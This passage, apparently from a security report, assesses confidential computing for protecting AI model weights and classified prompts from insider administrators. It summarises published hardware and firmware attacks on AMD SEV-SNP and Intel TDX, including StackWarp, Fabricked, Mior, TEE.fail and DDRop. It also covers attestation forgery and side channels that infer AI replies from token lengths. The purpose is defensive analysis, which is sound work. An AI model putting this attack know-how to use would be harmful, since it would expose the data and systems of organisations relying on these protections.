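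Where the keys are kept also matters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the service that holds a model's key:

| Location of the key service | Who could misuse it | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company that runs the model | The cloud company, or an intruder in the customer's account | Little extra work, but weak separation |
| A server controlled by the model owner | The people who run that server | Building a secure key service and protecting its network connection |
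| Inside the TEE | No outside administrator, unless the TEE fails | Building the service and preserving its keys when the TEE restarts |

Some cloud companies let customers create their own keys and upload them, an arrangement called "bring your own key". ANSSI says this does not solve the problem, because the customer still has to trust the company to use the keys properly. It recommends a key provider separate from the cloud company, or one that the customer runs. However, a failure of the cloud, the key provider or the connection between them can then stop the whole system. At an air-gapped site, the key service would also have to be on the isolated network, so the separation would depend on different staff and locked equipment.

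For particularly sensitive models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs a key. This gives an intruder less time to misuse it, but someone or something has to connect it whenever a model server restarts.

Daily administration also becomes harder. ANSSI warns that customers who remove the cloud company's software from their virtual machines may lose remote consoles and automatic setup. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists another obstacle, the difficulty of investigating a security incident without being able to inspect the protected memory. An agency would have to decide in advance what the guest virtual machine logs and who may read the logs, since they could contain the secrets it is trying to protect.

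### RAND's security levels for model weights

Some of the best-known advice on confidential computing for AI concerns the theft of model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, uses interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed hacking groups, and level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND considered level 5 unachievable at the time.

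RAND first includes confidential computing at level 4, "when available". Its main defences against insiders are at level 3 and do not require confidential computing. They include letting no more than 20 people copy the weights, requiring two people to approve changes to sensitive code and, every six months, screening staff who have access. This does not fit well with Kashyap's argument that an administrator's access alone disqualifies a system without hardware protection.

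However, weights are easier to guard than the analyst's report because they are so large. RAND suggests limiting the yearly output of the system that stores them to, for example, 5% of their size. For a model with 70 billion 2-byte weights, that is 7 GB a year, which is far too little to steal the model but enough for about 140,000 text documents of 50 KB. Limits on output therefore do little to protect prompts and answers, which gives an agency a reason to adopt confidential computing earlier than RAND's levels suggest.

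RAND sets three conditions for using the technique at level 4:

- The TEE must resist physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must be created in the TEE and never leave it.
- The TEE must run only signed code that experts have audited, and that code must output nothing except the model's response.

The GPUs available in 2024 did not meet the first condition, and NVIDIA's threat model still excludes physical attacks. RAND also requires four independent layers of security at level 4, each of which should hold if the others fail. Confidential computing is therefore only one part of the defence, a view close to ANSSI's.

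The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what current hardware lacks for security level 5. It is for AI companies facing an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts with a budget of up to $1 billion. It calls for an AI accelerator that can by itself block the host from accessing its memory. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs instead depend on a TEE in the main processor to isolate memory and check code, so a flaw in an AMD or Intel processor could also weaken the GPU's protection.

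Thiergart and colleagues also want accelerators to check how approved operations are combined, because a hostile host could run individually harmless operations in an order that leaks data. They advise buyers to approach chipmakers while new chips are still being designed, because such features take years to develop.

### How experts rank confidential computing

RAND reported "overwhelming agreement" among its experts that confidential computing was an important next step for protecting weights, although they did not consider it ready for production yet in mid-2024. Two years later, Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among possible AI security projects, behind, in order, a national strategy to deter attacks on AI, sharing information about threats, and controlling the permissions of AI agents.

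Gekker and colleagues used five interviews to draw up a list of 60 possible projects. A workshop of 14 people from industry, government and civil society added ideas and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers then converted the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions they had given participants, and averaged them. Confidential computing scored 42.73. Participants agreed closely about it, with a standard deviation of 0.52 on the original scale, compared with an average of 0.89 for all 68 projects.

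The exact rank means less than the agreement, because the converted scale gives so much weight to a score of 5. Participants could skip projects, and an average of 42.73 is what eleven people would produce if four gave a 5 and seven gave a 4:

(4 × 100 + 7 × 10) / 11 = 42.73.

If one of those four had given a 4 instead, the average would have fallen to about 34.5, near the bottom of the top ten. The result is stronger evidence that this small group considered the technique important than that it belongs in fourth place.

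Confidential computing did much worse on cost-effectiveness. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted the organisations already working on it. They then calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing projects + 1)).

Confidential computing scored 0.02, the lowest of the 20 projects with published figures. A library of AI security resources scored highest, at 2.29, although participants considered it much less important. The formula divides the credit among everyone working on a problem, so a project scores poorly if it is difficult or many others are working on it. The low score is a reason to hesitate before funding another effort to develop the technology, but it does not show that an agency would get poor value from buying an existing product.

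These endorsements are not independent of one another. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav worked on both RAND's 2024 report and the 2026 ranking. Lahav also co-founded Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which wrote the 2025 design paper with Anthropic. Irregular sells security assessments to AI companies and governments, and Gekker and colleagues disclose that it could profit from some of their recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check the 2026 paper for bias, but the overlap still makes the three publications' agreement less persuasive.

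## Laboratory attacks that need only control of the host's software

Kashyap's claim that no administrator can read the contents of a TEE has not held up in the laboratory. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least seven ways to defeat AMD's SEV-SNP through the host's software. A rogue administrator or someone with stolen credentials could in principle use them without physical access to the server. SecurityWeek names similar attackers, rogue employees of a cloud provider and intruders in its systems, but considers one of these attacks, StackWarp, unlikely to be used outside a laboratory.

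### StackWarp

A running program keeps a stack, an area of memory that records its unfinished tasks and where to resume each one. The processor's stack pointer marks the current position in the stack. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) showed that a hypervisor can shift this pointer inside a confidential virtual machine. The attack depends on hyperthreading, which lets one processor core run two streams of instructions at once. An undocumented switch turns off the component that tracks the pointer, and an attacker who flips it from one stream can move the other stream's pointer by a chosen amount. The program in the virtual machine then reads the wrong value or resumes in the wrong place, even though the hypervisor never decrypts anything.

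The flaw appeared in all eight processors that Zhang and colleagues tested, from AMD's Zen 1 design of 2017 to the current Zen 5. They used it in four attacks:

| What the attacker gained | Successful attempts | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A private key for RSA, a common signature method | 49 of 100 | Under 0.1 seconds |
| A login to the virtual machine without the password | 7 of 10 | Under 8 seconds |
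| Full rights for an ordinary user of the virtual machine | 16 of 20 | Under 8 seconds |
| Control of the operating system's core | 10 of 10 | Not reported |

The last test is weaker evidence about servers because it ran on a laptop processor that does not support SEV. Failed attempts did not crash the virtual machine, so an attacker can keep trying. If each login attempt succeeds 70% of the time, three attempts give a 97% chance of getting in.

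The theft of the RSA key required only one error at the right moment. An RSA key is secure as long as nobody can work out two secret prime numbers, p and q, from their product N. To save time, many programs calculate a signature separately for p and for q, then combine the halves. If an error spoils only the p half, the correct signature S and the faulty one Ŝ still agree on the q half. Their difference is therefore a multiple of q, and

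q = gcd(S − Ŝ, N),

where gcd is the greatest common divisor, which a computer finds almost instantly. With p = 5 and q = 7, for example, a correct signature of 17 and a faulty one of 24 differ by 7, which reveals q. If the stolen key identified the analyst's model server to its users, the administrator could impersonate the server.

A host administrator could use the login attack to enter the guest as a user, then use the attack on user rights to become a guest administrator and read the classified report. A dedicated model server rarely needs password logins, so an agency can close this route by building a virtual machine that doesn't accept them.

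AMD rated the flaw as low severity, according to SC Media. That rating is a poor guide for confidential virtual machines, because SEV-SNP is meant to protect them from a hostile host. It makes sense for ordinary virtual machines, whose users already trust the host.

### Attacks on the ownership table

The AMD Secure Processor sets up SEV-SNP's ownership table, the Reverse Map Table, when the server starts, and several attacks interfere with that step. *RMPocalypse* (October 2025) showed that overwriting eight bytes of the table at the right time breaks the protection on every generation of AMD processor that supports SEV-SNP.

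Fabricked, made public in April 2026, exploits the network that carries data between the parts of an AMD chip. The server's start-up firmware (the BIOS or UEFI) sets some of the routes on this network. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) altered the firmware so that the Secure Processor's writes never reached the ownership table. The server started normally, but the table no longer kept the hypervisor out.

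Schlüter and colleagues could then switch on debugging in a protected virtual machine, which allows the host to read and change its memory. They could also forge attestation reports. An administrator might therefore switch debugging on after an agency had confirmed it was off and sent the classified report. SEV-SNP's own mechanisms did not detect the change. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack has a 100% success rate and that AMD has released firmware fixes for Zen 3, 4 and 5.

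*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) achieves much the same result without altered firmware. A processor keeps recent data in small, fast caches and copies it to main memory later, so the two can briefly differ. *Staleus* shows that the hypervisor can change a setting to make the Secure Processor ignore the caches. The Secure Processor may then read an outdated value from main memory, or the cache may overwrite what the Secure Processor has just written there. The attack uses this mismatch to falsify the Secure Processor's record of a virtual machine, including whether debugging is allowed. It worked every time on the Zen 4 and Zen 5 server processors tested.

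In November 2026, a team at ETH Zurich that included some of the researchers behind RMPocalypse and Fabricked published the Mior attack. Like Fabricked, it requires control of the hypervisor and the start-up firmware, but it also requires a device such as a graphics card. The team redirected the Secure Processor's writes to the card's memory, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). When the Secure Processor checked its work, the card returned the expected values, although part of the real table was still empty. The team could read and write the virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, and the attack worked even with ciphertext hiding switched on.

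*Mior* (2026) describes the attack as software-only, even though it uses the card. That may be fair for an AI server, which already has many graphics processors, so an administrator might not have to install anything. The team tested only one Zen 5 processor. It suspects that Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors are also vulnerable, but it had no machine with those processors whose firmware it could change.

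Fixing one of these flaws does not fix the others. AMD's fix for Fabricked did not stop Mior because the two have different causes. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, from the same team as Fabricked, argues that the chip's internal network has too many interacting settings for anyone to test or verify them all. Buyers should therefore expect more flaws of this kind.

### The key seed of AMD's Milan processors

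An AMD chip derives its signing key from a root seed, a secret number in its fuses, which are tiny links that the factory burns to store permanent data. To tie the key to the firmware version, it applies a hash function H repeatedly:

s₂₅₅ = root seed, sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ).

In simplified form, firmware with version number 3 receives s₃ and derives its signing key from it. Anyone who breaks into that firmware can calculate s₂ and s₁ but cannot reverse the hash to find s₄. But an attacker with the root seed can calculate every value in the chain.

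Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed from Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using only software. Earlier extractions had required physical tampering. Shen and Qin needed full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware. An administrator can often replace the firmware through the small management computer on the server's motherboard.

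The attack combines an old flaw with a new one. AMD disclosed in 2021 that Milan could accept altered firmware. The faulty code is permanent, so AMD could not repair chips it had already sold. Instead, it gave later firmware higher version numbers. Intruders could still load the old firmware, but the keys they obtained would show that it was outdated. Shen and Qin then found that AMD had blocked this firmware from reading the secret fuses but not from burning more of them. They used this oversight to develop two ways to recover the whole seed.

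AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. But AMD overlooked the purpose of the version numbers. It had accepted that attackers could run old firmware on Milan and relied on the hash chain to limit the damage. With the root seed, an attacker can sign a report for any version, including one that AMD has not released, so no later update will expose the forgery.

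The demonstration does not cover newer processors. Zen 4 and Zen 5 check the decrypted firmware before running it, which stops the first step. AMD's certificates identify the processor generation, so an agency can protect itself by refusing reports from Milan chips, but it would have to replace any Milan servers it owns.

### Why a stolen signing key is worse than a memory leak

Reading one virtual machine's memory exposes only what that machine is processing, but an attacker with a chip's root seed can forge an attestation report for a machine that has no protection at all. For example, a rogue administrator with the seed from one of the agency's Milan servers could set up an ordinary virtual machine on unprotected hardware, then write a report that lists the approved software, current firmware and disabled debugging, and includes their own public key. The signature would be valid, so the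 key broker would encrypt the document key with the administrator's public key and send it.

The theft also lets the administrator present forged reports for new documents long after losing access to the original server, until somebody stops accepting that chip. The administrator can also run altered software, so the analyst might receive a false summary through a connection that passes every check.

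An agency can limit this by accepting reports only from chips on its own list, which would make a seed stolen from another organisation's processor useless against it. The list would not stop the insider the agency most needs to guard against, an administrator who steals the seed from one of the agency's own servers.

Some attackers may not need to forge anything. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of attested TLS, which combines attestation with the standard protocol for encrypted web connections. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the study tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and none reliably stopped an attacker from showing a user a genuine machine's report while diverting the user's data to a compromised one. The flaw affected the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages with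 AI. The protocol checks what software is running but not which machine is running it, so an agency has another reason to keep a list of its own chips.

### Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs

Most of these attacks concern AMD, but that does not show that Intel's TDX is safer overall. TDX does avoid some of them. Staleus works by misleading a separate security processor, which TDX does not have, and Zhang and colleagues found no equivalent of StackWarp on the one Intel server processor they examined. But AMD also publishes more of its code, so researchers can find more of its flaws. Schlüter and colleagues had to abandon an attempt to study how Intel checks its chips' internal routes because Intel keeps the mechanism secret.

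Intel's protection has failed too. In 2024 researchers disclosed Heckler, in which the hypervisor sends a virtual machine unexpected interrupts, signals that make a processor stop and deal with something else. It worked on both TDX and SEV-SNP (SecurityWeek, *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks*). In November 2026 Intel disclosed critical flaws in its TDX software (Kovacs, 2026, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*). Intel and AMD announced more than 200 vulnerabilities in the same round, some of which had no fix yet. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker with added hardware could also forge TDX attestation reports.

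None of the AMD attacks breaks into the GPU, but an attacker who controls the confidential virtual machine's memory may not need to. The analyst's prompt and the model's answer pass through that memory, which also holds the keys that encrypt the virtual machine's traffic with the GPU. The GPU's protection is uncertain, because Gu and colleagues could not inspect the secret parts of NVIDIA's software.

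### Leakage while the encryption holds

A side channel can reveal data even when the processor enforces every access rule. One comes from SEV-SNP's encryption, which lets a hypervisor detect when the memory at an address returns to an earlier value. The hypervisor can also move encrypted pages between addresses. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) combined these properties to test guesses about a virtual machine's memory and recovered keys and passwords. AMD released mitigations for Heracles and a related attack, Relocate-Vote, in October 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). Shen and Qin also cite CipherSteal, an attack of this type that steals the inputs of neural networks running in a TEE.

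The hypervisor can also watch which pages a virtual machine uses, because it manages them. For a language model, that could be enough to reveal the text. The model begins by looking up each token's vector in a large table. In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector has 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each:

4,096 × 2 bytes = 8,192 bytes = 2 pages.

Each token has its own pair of pages if the table starts at a page boundary. If the processor did the lookup, a hypervisor that recorded the order of page accesses could reconstruct the prompt without decrypting any pages. Most large AI servers do the lookup on the GPU, where the host cannot track it this way. The software that prepares the text still runs on the processor, so its developers should check whether its memory accesses depend on the words.

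Power consumption can also leak secrets. PowerHooK recovers bytes of an encryption key from the processor's own power readings by making the processor repeat the same code, which averages out the noise. AMD answered that the attack exploits known weaknesses and relies on a power-reporting interface, which a supported SEV-SNP configuration can restrict. Researchers have also shown that a hypervisor can spy through the features that divide cache space and memory bandwidth among virtual machines. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* treats those techniques as outside SEV-SNP's threat model, so an agency shouldn't expect AMD to fix them. Programmers can reduce such leaks by writing code whose timing and memory use do not depend on secret values, but few would try to rewrite a whole AI system that way.

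Skyfall, which became public with Mior in November 2026, exploits data left in a processor's cache. To save time, AMD processors predict where in the cache a value is, using a short code calculated from its address. Different addresses can share a code. *SKYFALL* explains that an attacker can pick an address with the same code as a protected address and use the processor's wrong prediction to extract the protected value.

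The team, from ETH Zurich and Google, made a virtual machine fail to start, which left part of its saved state in the cache. They recovered a disk encryption key and values from the machine's registers. To get the key, they altered the virtual machine to pause at the right moment. A real attacker could not do that, but could use a known technique that runs the machine one instruction at a time.

The length of an encrypted reply can also reveal some of its content. Many AI services send each token as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides each token's text but usually not its length, so someone watching the network can see the sequence of token lengths. In 2024 researchers at Ben-Gurion University trained a language model to guess text from such sequences. They accurately reconstructed 29% of AI assistants' replies and identified the topic of 55%. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers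 reported that, in tests of 28 models, message sizes and timing could reveal whether a conversation was about a chosen topic.

The analyst's host administrator would be well placed to carry out this attack, because all the virtual machine's network traffic passes through the host. A processor update will not prevent it, so the service has to disguise the lengths by adding random padding, which uses more bandwidth, or by sending tokens in larger groups, which makes the answer appear less smoothly. A service that waits until the answer is complete and pads it to a standard size would reveal very little.

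### How fast fixes arrive

Researchers usually tell AMD about a flaw months before publishing, which gives it time to prepare a fix. The table shows the status of fixes for the main attacks of 2026. Microcode is low-level software inside the processor that the manufacturer can update.

| Attack | Control needed | Public | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Hypervisor | January 2026 | Microcode, from mid-2025 |
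| Fabricked | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | April 2026 | Firmware for Zen 3, 4 and 5 |
| Milan key seed | Whole host, including firmware | May 2026 | None; AMD considers it unnecessary |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | By August 2026 | AMD has issued an advisory |
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | November 2026 | Microcode dated August; start-up firmware planned for November |
| Mior | Hypervisor, start-up firmware and a device | November 2026 | Secure Processor firmware dated August; start-up firmware planned for December |

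Zhang and colleagues reported StackWarp to AMD on March 24, 2025. AMD released updates for its newest server processors on June 30 and July 14, according to its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*. Operators who installed them promptly were protected from StackWarp about six months before the attack became public. In idw's *StackWarp* (2026), Zhang advises operators to install the microcode and, on affected machines, to turn off hyperthreading temporarily for the virtual machines that most need protection. Turning it off would reduce how much work each server can do.

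The Mior attack became public before all the fixes were available. AMD planned to send its start-up firmware to server makers in December 2026, who must then test it and pass it on to their customers.

Some fixes also require work by the virtual machine's owner. In November 2026 Google Cloud warned of three flaws in recent AMD processors that could leak data between programs in the same virtual machine. *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that customers had to update their operating systems and then stop and restart each virtual machine. An air-gapped site would also have to bring in every update by hand and interrupt its models to install it.

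### Whether attestation reveals an unpatched server

An attestation report includes the versions of the processor's firmware and microcode, so it can reveal a missing update. AMD's StackWarp notice gives the lowest microcode version that a verifier should accept for each processor. But the verifier has to enforce that minimum, and the sample policy in NIST's draft leaves the equivalent check switched off.

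Requiring a minimum firmware version should also expose most servers on which an attacker can forge reports with Fabricked or Mior. Those attacks falsify the description of the virtual machine, but the signing key still depends on the firmware version, so a server without the fix would produce a report with an old version number. The requirement would not expose a forger using the leaked root seed of a Milan chip, who can choose the version too.

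The agency also has to repeat the check after each update. A virtual machine that passed in October may be running on vulnerable firmware in November, with the key it received still in its memory. The agency would need to raise the minimum, require a fresh report and restart any machine that fails. Raising the minimum before patching its servers would lock the agency out of its own models, but until it raises the minimum, it knowingly accepts machines with a published flaw.

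### The skill and access an attacker needs

An administrator can copy the memory of an ordinary virtual machine with a standard command. To attack a confidential one, the researchers had to uncover undocumented features, alter firmware or time an interruption to a single instruction. The insiders in the known criminal cases used far simpler methods.

Discovering an attack takes most of the skill. Researchers have published code for StackWarp, Fabricked, Mior and the Milan attack. Someone still has to adapt the code to a particular server and set of programs, but a foreign intelligence service could do that for an administrator it had recruited. Microsoft's digital escorts, many of whom did not understand the commands they entered, show how a person with access could run such a tool without knowing what it does.

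Fabricked, Mior and the Milan attack all need control of both the hypervisor and the firmware, so agencies can make them harder by separating the two. If one team runs the hypervisor and another holds the credentials for the motherboard's management computer, a single stolen password should not be enough. Changes to start-up firmware also take effect only when the server restarts, so the agency can investigate unscheduled restarts. A few servers also have memory modules that software can reprogram to report a false size. According to AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, an attacker with full rights on the host could use such a module to overwrite a virtual machine's memory, so buyers should ask for modules that lock this information.

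Separating the teams would not stop StackWarp, Staleus or Skyfall, which require control of only the hypervisor. An agency's defence against these attacks depends on installing fixes quickly and refusing to release keys to unpatched servers.

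## Laboratory attacks that need physical access

A technician who replaces a faulty memory module in the analyst's server also has insider access, even without a password. In a commercial cloud, that technician works for the provider. An agency with its own data centre employs or contracts its technicians, so hardware tampering becomes one of its own insider risks. ANSSI and NVIDIA both exclude physical attacks from what confidential computing can stop. Four attacks published since autumn 2025 show how much this exclusion matters.

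All four attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot, in the path of the signals to and from the processor. The attacker also needs control of the host's software. One administrator with a key to the server room could carry out such an attack alone, or an administrator and a technician could do it together. DDR5 is the type of memory in current servers, and DDR4 is its predecessor.

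| Attack | Made public | Memory | What the interposer does | Protection affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Watches encrypted data | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Redirects reads and writes | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Watches encrypted data | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Makes writes disappear | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

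SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program, not a whole virtual machine. It still matters for TDX because SGX programs sign TDX's attestation reports.

### Repeatable encryption and missing freshness

The four attacks exploit the way servers encrypt their memory. In simplified form, the processor calculates

encrypted data = E(key, address, value),

where E is the encryption function. Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next, which is why a hypervisor watching SEV-SNP's encrypted memory can recognise a value that returns. Someone watching the memory connection can do the same. Someone who can interfere with the connection can also put old encrypted data back, and it will decrypt correctly. Engineers call the missing guarantee freshness: the processor cannot tell whether it is reading the latest value written to an address.

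AMD's ownership table prevents the hypervisor from restoring old data, and ciphertext hiding prevents it from watching encrypted values. Both work inside the processor, so they cannot control what happens on the wires outside it.

Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers offered stronger protection because its encryption included a number that changed at every write, so repeated values looked different. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting physical attacks, says that Intel discontinued this version partly for performance reasons. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, says that the change to repeatable encryption allowed Intel to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. A confidential virtual machine running a large AI model could not fit in 512 MB.

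Restoring freshness would take extra storage and time. In the designs that *SecDDR* (2022) discusses, the processor stores an 8-byte code with each 64-byte block of data to detect changes. An attacker can still put back an old block with its old code, and the two will match. To prevent this, the processor can arrange the codes, or counters that record each write, in a tree. It uses each entry to check several entries below, and the top entry stays inside the processor, out of the attacker's reach.

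If each entry confirms eight others, the tree needs 8 levels to protect 512 MB (about 8.4 million blocks) and 12 levels to protect 1 TB (about 17 billion blocks). At 1 TB, the codes alone fill another 128 GB. The processor may have to check several levels before it can trust one value from memory. Keeping frequently used entries on the chip can save time, but *SecDDR* notes that the checks still add delay and memory traffic.

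A future processor could include such protection, but existing servers would not benefit. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the part of the processor that encrypts memory. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic as of 2026.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

WireTap, from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only monitors the memory connection. The team compiled a dictionary that matches encrypted values to the original ones. Intel (2025) says this method works on data with few possible values. A classified report would be hard to read this way because its text is too varied. A signing calculation is an easier target because it repeatedly uses values from a small table. WireTap recovered the key that an SGX server uses to sign its attestation reports.

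Each server has its own signing key, but the test equipment maker Keysight (2025) points out that a verifier cannot tell from a report whether the key that signed it was stolen. An attacker can therefore use one stolen key to sign reports for other machines, as with the root seed of a Milan chip.

Battering RAM can also change what the processor reads. Its interposer behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The attacker can then corrupt encrypted memory or replay its old contents. According to KU Leuven, whose researchers took part, the device cost less than 50 euros. An earlier attack by the same team, BadRAM, used memory modules that reported a false size. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, but Battering RAM showed that the underlying weakness remained.

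Both attacks worked only with DDR4, but the Battering RAM team warned that a more advanced interposer might work with DDR5, SecurityWeek reported. Within a month, TEE.fail showed that DDR5 was vulnerable too, so an agency cannot avoid the problem just by buying new servers.

### TEE.fail

Earlier researchers had put the cost of equipment for monitoring server memory at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues monitored it for less than $1,000, using second-hand electronics, tweezers and simple soldering irons. They tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5.

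The equipment could monitor only one memory channel, but an Intel server needs at least eight DDR5 modules, with 16 channels in total, to run TDX. The researchers therefore changed the host's operating system so that the data they wanted would pass through the monitored channel. They also had to slow the memory down. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes, though that figure does not include building the equipment or gaining control of the host.

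On an Intel server, Chuang and colleagues stole the key that certifies the server's other signing keys after observing a single signing operation. They could then create new signing keys and produce a valid report for any machine, including one with no protection. The server had current firmware and a fully trusted status, so requiring a minimum firmware version, which exposes forgeries made with some of the software attacks, would not have helped.

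On AMD, the researchers stole a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, even though ciphertext hiding was on. The program came from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and its developers had written it so that its timing would not reveal the key. This did not protect the key from an attacker who could recognise the encrypted values.

### How TEE.fail got past NVIDIA's attestation

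The GPU's attestation report describes only the GPU, so users rely on the processor's report to know what kind of virtual machine is using the GPU.

Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report with the stolen Intel key, then presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. Both reports passed the checks, although the applications, including a front end for a language model, were running without any TEE protection. The researchers did not read any GPU's protected memory or steal a GPU's key.

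They demonstrated this on applications built with dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running programs in TDX. A stricter verifier might reject a GPU report from the wrong machine, for example by keeping a list of which GPUs belong to which servers. This would block the borrowed report but not the forged one. If the attacker used a genuine GPU in the same server, the fake virtual machine would set up the encrypted connection to it. The attacker would then hold its keys and could read the analyst's prompt before it reached the GPU.

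### DDRop

Schlüter and colleagues' attacks on AMD stop the Secure Processor from setting up memory correctly, and DDRop interferes with Intel's TDX module in a similar way from outside the chip. Its interposer makes the memory module discard a write and hides the error from the processor. The old data stays in memory, and the processor later accepts it as current. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that this is the first interposer attack to alter the data a DDR5 server reads rather than only observe it.

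DDRop is also much easier to hide than TEE.fail. It runs at the memory's full speed and does not need bulky laboratory equipment. De Meulemeester and colleagues priced the parts at $159 per device, excluding research and assembly, and say that someone can install it in minutes. After that one visit, the attacker can do everything through software. The team has published the designs.

On TDX, the attack gave a virtual machine controlled by the attacker access to any part of the server's memory. The researchers used this in two ways:

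- **Copying another virtual machine's memory.** They overwrote the setting that blocks debugging. The new data decrypted to random values, so each attempt had a 50% chance of turning debugging on. If an attacker can keep trying, five attempts give a 97% chance. The host could then copy the memory in readable form and restore the original setting, leaving the victim's attestation status unchanged.
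- **Disguising a doctored virtual machine.** They replaced the recorded launch measurement of their own virtual machine with that of an approved one. TDX then signed a report containing the false measurement.

The second result is harder to defend against than a stolen key because the agency's own processor signs the report. Checking the processor against a list of approved chips will not detect the fraud, and the key broker would treat the altered virtual machine as the approved one.

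TDX has an optional mode called cryptographic integrity, which adds a stronger check on memory. Agencies have good reason to turn it on because it would stop an attacker from tampering with another customer's virtual machine in this way, though the attacker could still disguise their own virtual machine. DDRop can also interfere with virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP, but the team demonstrated the forged measurement on TDX.

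### The dispute over physical attacks

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to the Battering RAM team. Intel had already declared WireTap and Battering RAM out of scope and said TEE.fail did not change its position. Intel and AMD also received advance notice of DDRop.

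AMD does sometimes release fixes for physical attacks that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates, the first from December 2025, against an attack on the Secure Processor that requires physical access. AMD may have responded differently in this case because firmware is easier to change than the circuits that encrypt memory.

The exclusion is more reasonable for some buyers than for others. Chuang and colleagues observe that manufacturers designed server TEEs for data centres, where they rely on the operator for physical security. Many customers, however, use a TEE because they do not want to trust the operator. BuilderNet, a system for the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that processes millions of dollars a month, is one example. The researchers showed that a malicious operator could extract its secrets and profit from seeing other people's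 trades in advance.

Researchers also disagree about the purpose of memory encryption. In a doctoral thesis, Wilke explains that access restrictions stop attacks by other software, while encryption is meant to stop physical attacks. On that view, encryption fails at its main purpose against WireTap and TEE.fail. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes a narrower purpose, which is to protect against passive physical attacks but not against active tampering, such as with an interposer. That distinction is hard to apply to TEE.fail, because an attacker has to install its interposer, but the interposer then only observes memory traffic.

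Keysight argues that excluding physical attacks made sense when the equipment cost a million dollars, but no longer does now that graduate students can build it cheaply. The lower cost widens the group of possible attackers, but the old price did little to protect classified systems because a foreign intelligence service could easily have paid it. For these systems, the published designs matter more than the lower cost, for the same reason that the published code matters for the software attacks.

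Advertising has added to the confusion. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* criticises the "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" of companies that use TEEs. One example is the claim in RAND's online guide that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof.

### How much a locked data centre helps

The usual answer to these attacks is that outsiders cannot reach the servers. *Attestable Audit* (2026), which proposes a way to check private software inside a TEE, recommends commercial clouds because their operators tightly control entry to the data centres and often keep the locations secret. It also recommends a neutral host with nothing to gain from cheating.

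This answer is strong against a stranger and reasonably strong against TEE.fail. A guard or camera operator has a fair chance of noticing laboratory equipment wired to an open server, and monitoring software could detect the slower memory. The answer is weaker against someone whose job is to open servers. Keeping the building's location secret does not protect against the people who work there, and a technician with permission to replace memory modules could fit DDRop during a repair. A guard would probably not recognise the extra board.

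A neutral host does not solve this problem either. A cloud company may have no interest in the analyst's report, but a foreign government may bribe or threaten one of its employees. The Battering RAM team also listed data-centre technicians, the police and tampering during manufacture or shipping as possible routes to a server. Locking the server room would not protect the agency against an interposer installed before delivery.

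Agencies can make these attacks harder by giving server-room access and control of the host's software to different people, since all four attacks require both. They can also seal the servers and have a second person inspect the memory slots after each delivery or repair. These precautions work only if staff follow them every time, and NSA staff did not do so with the agency's server racks.

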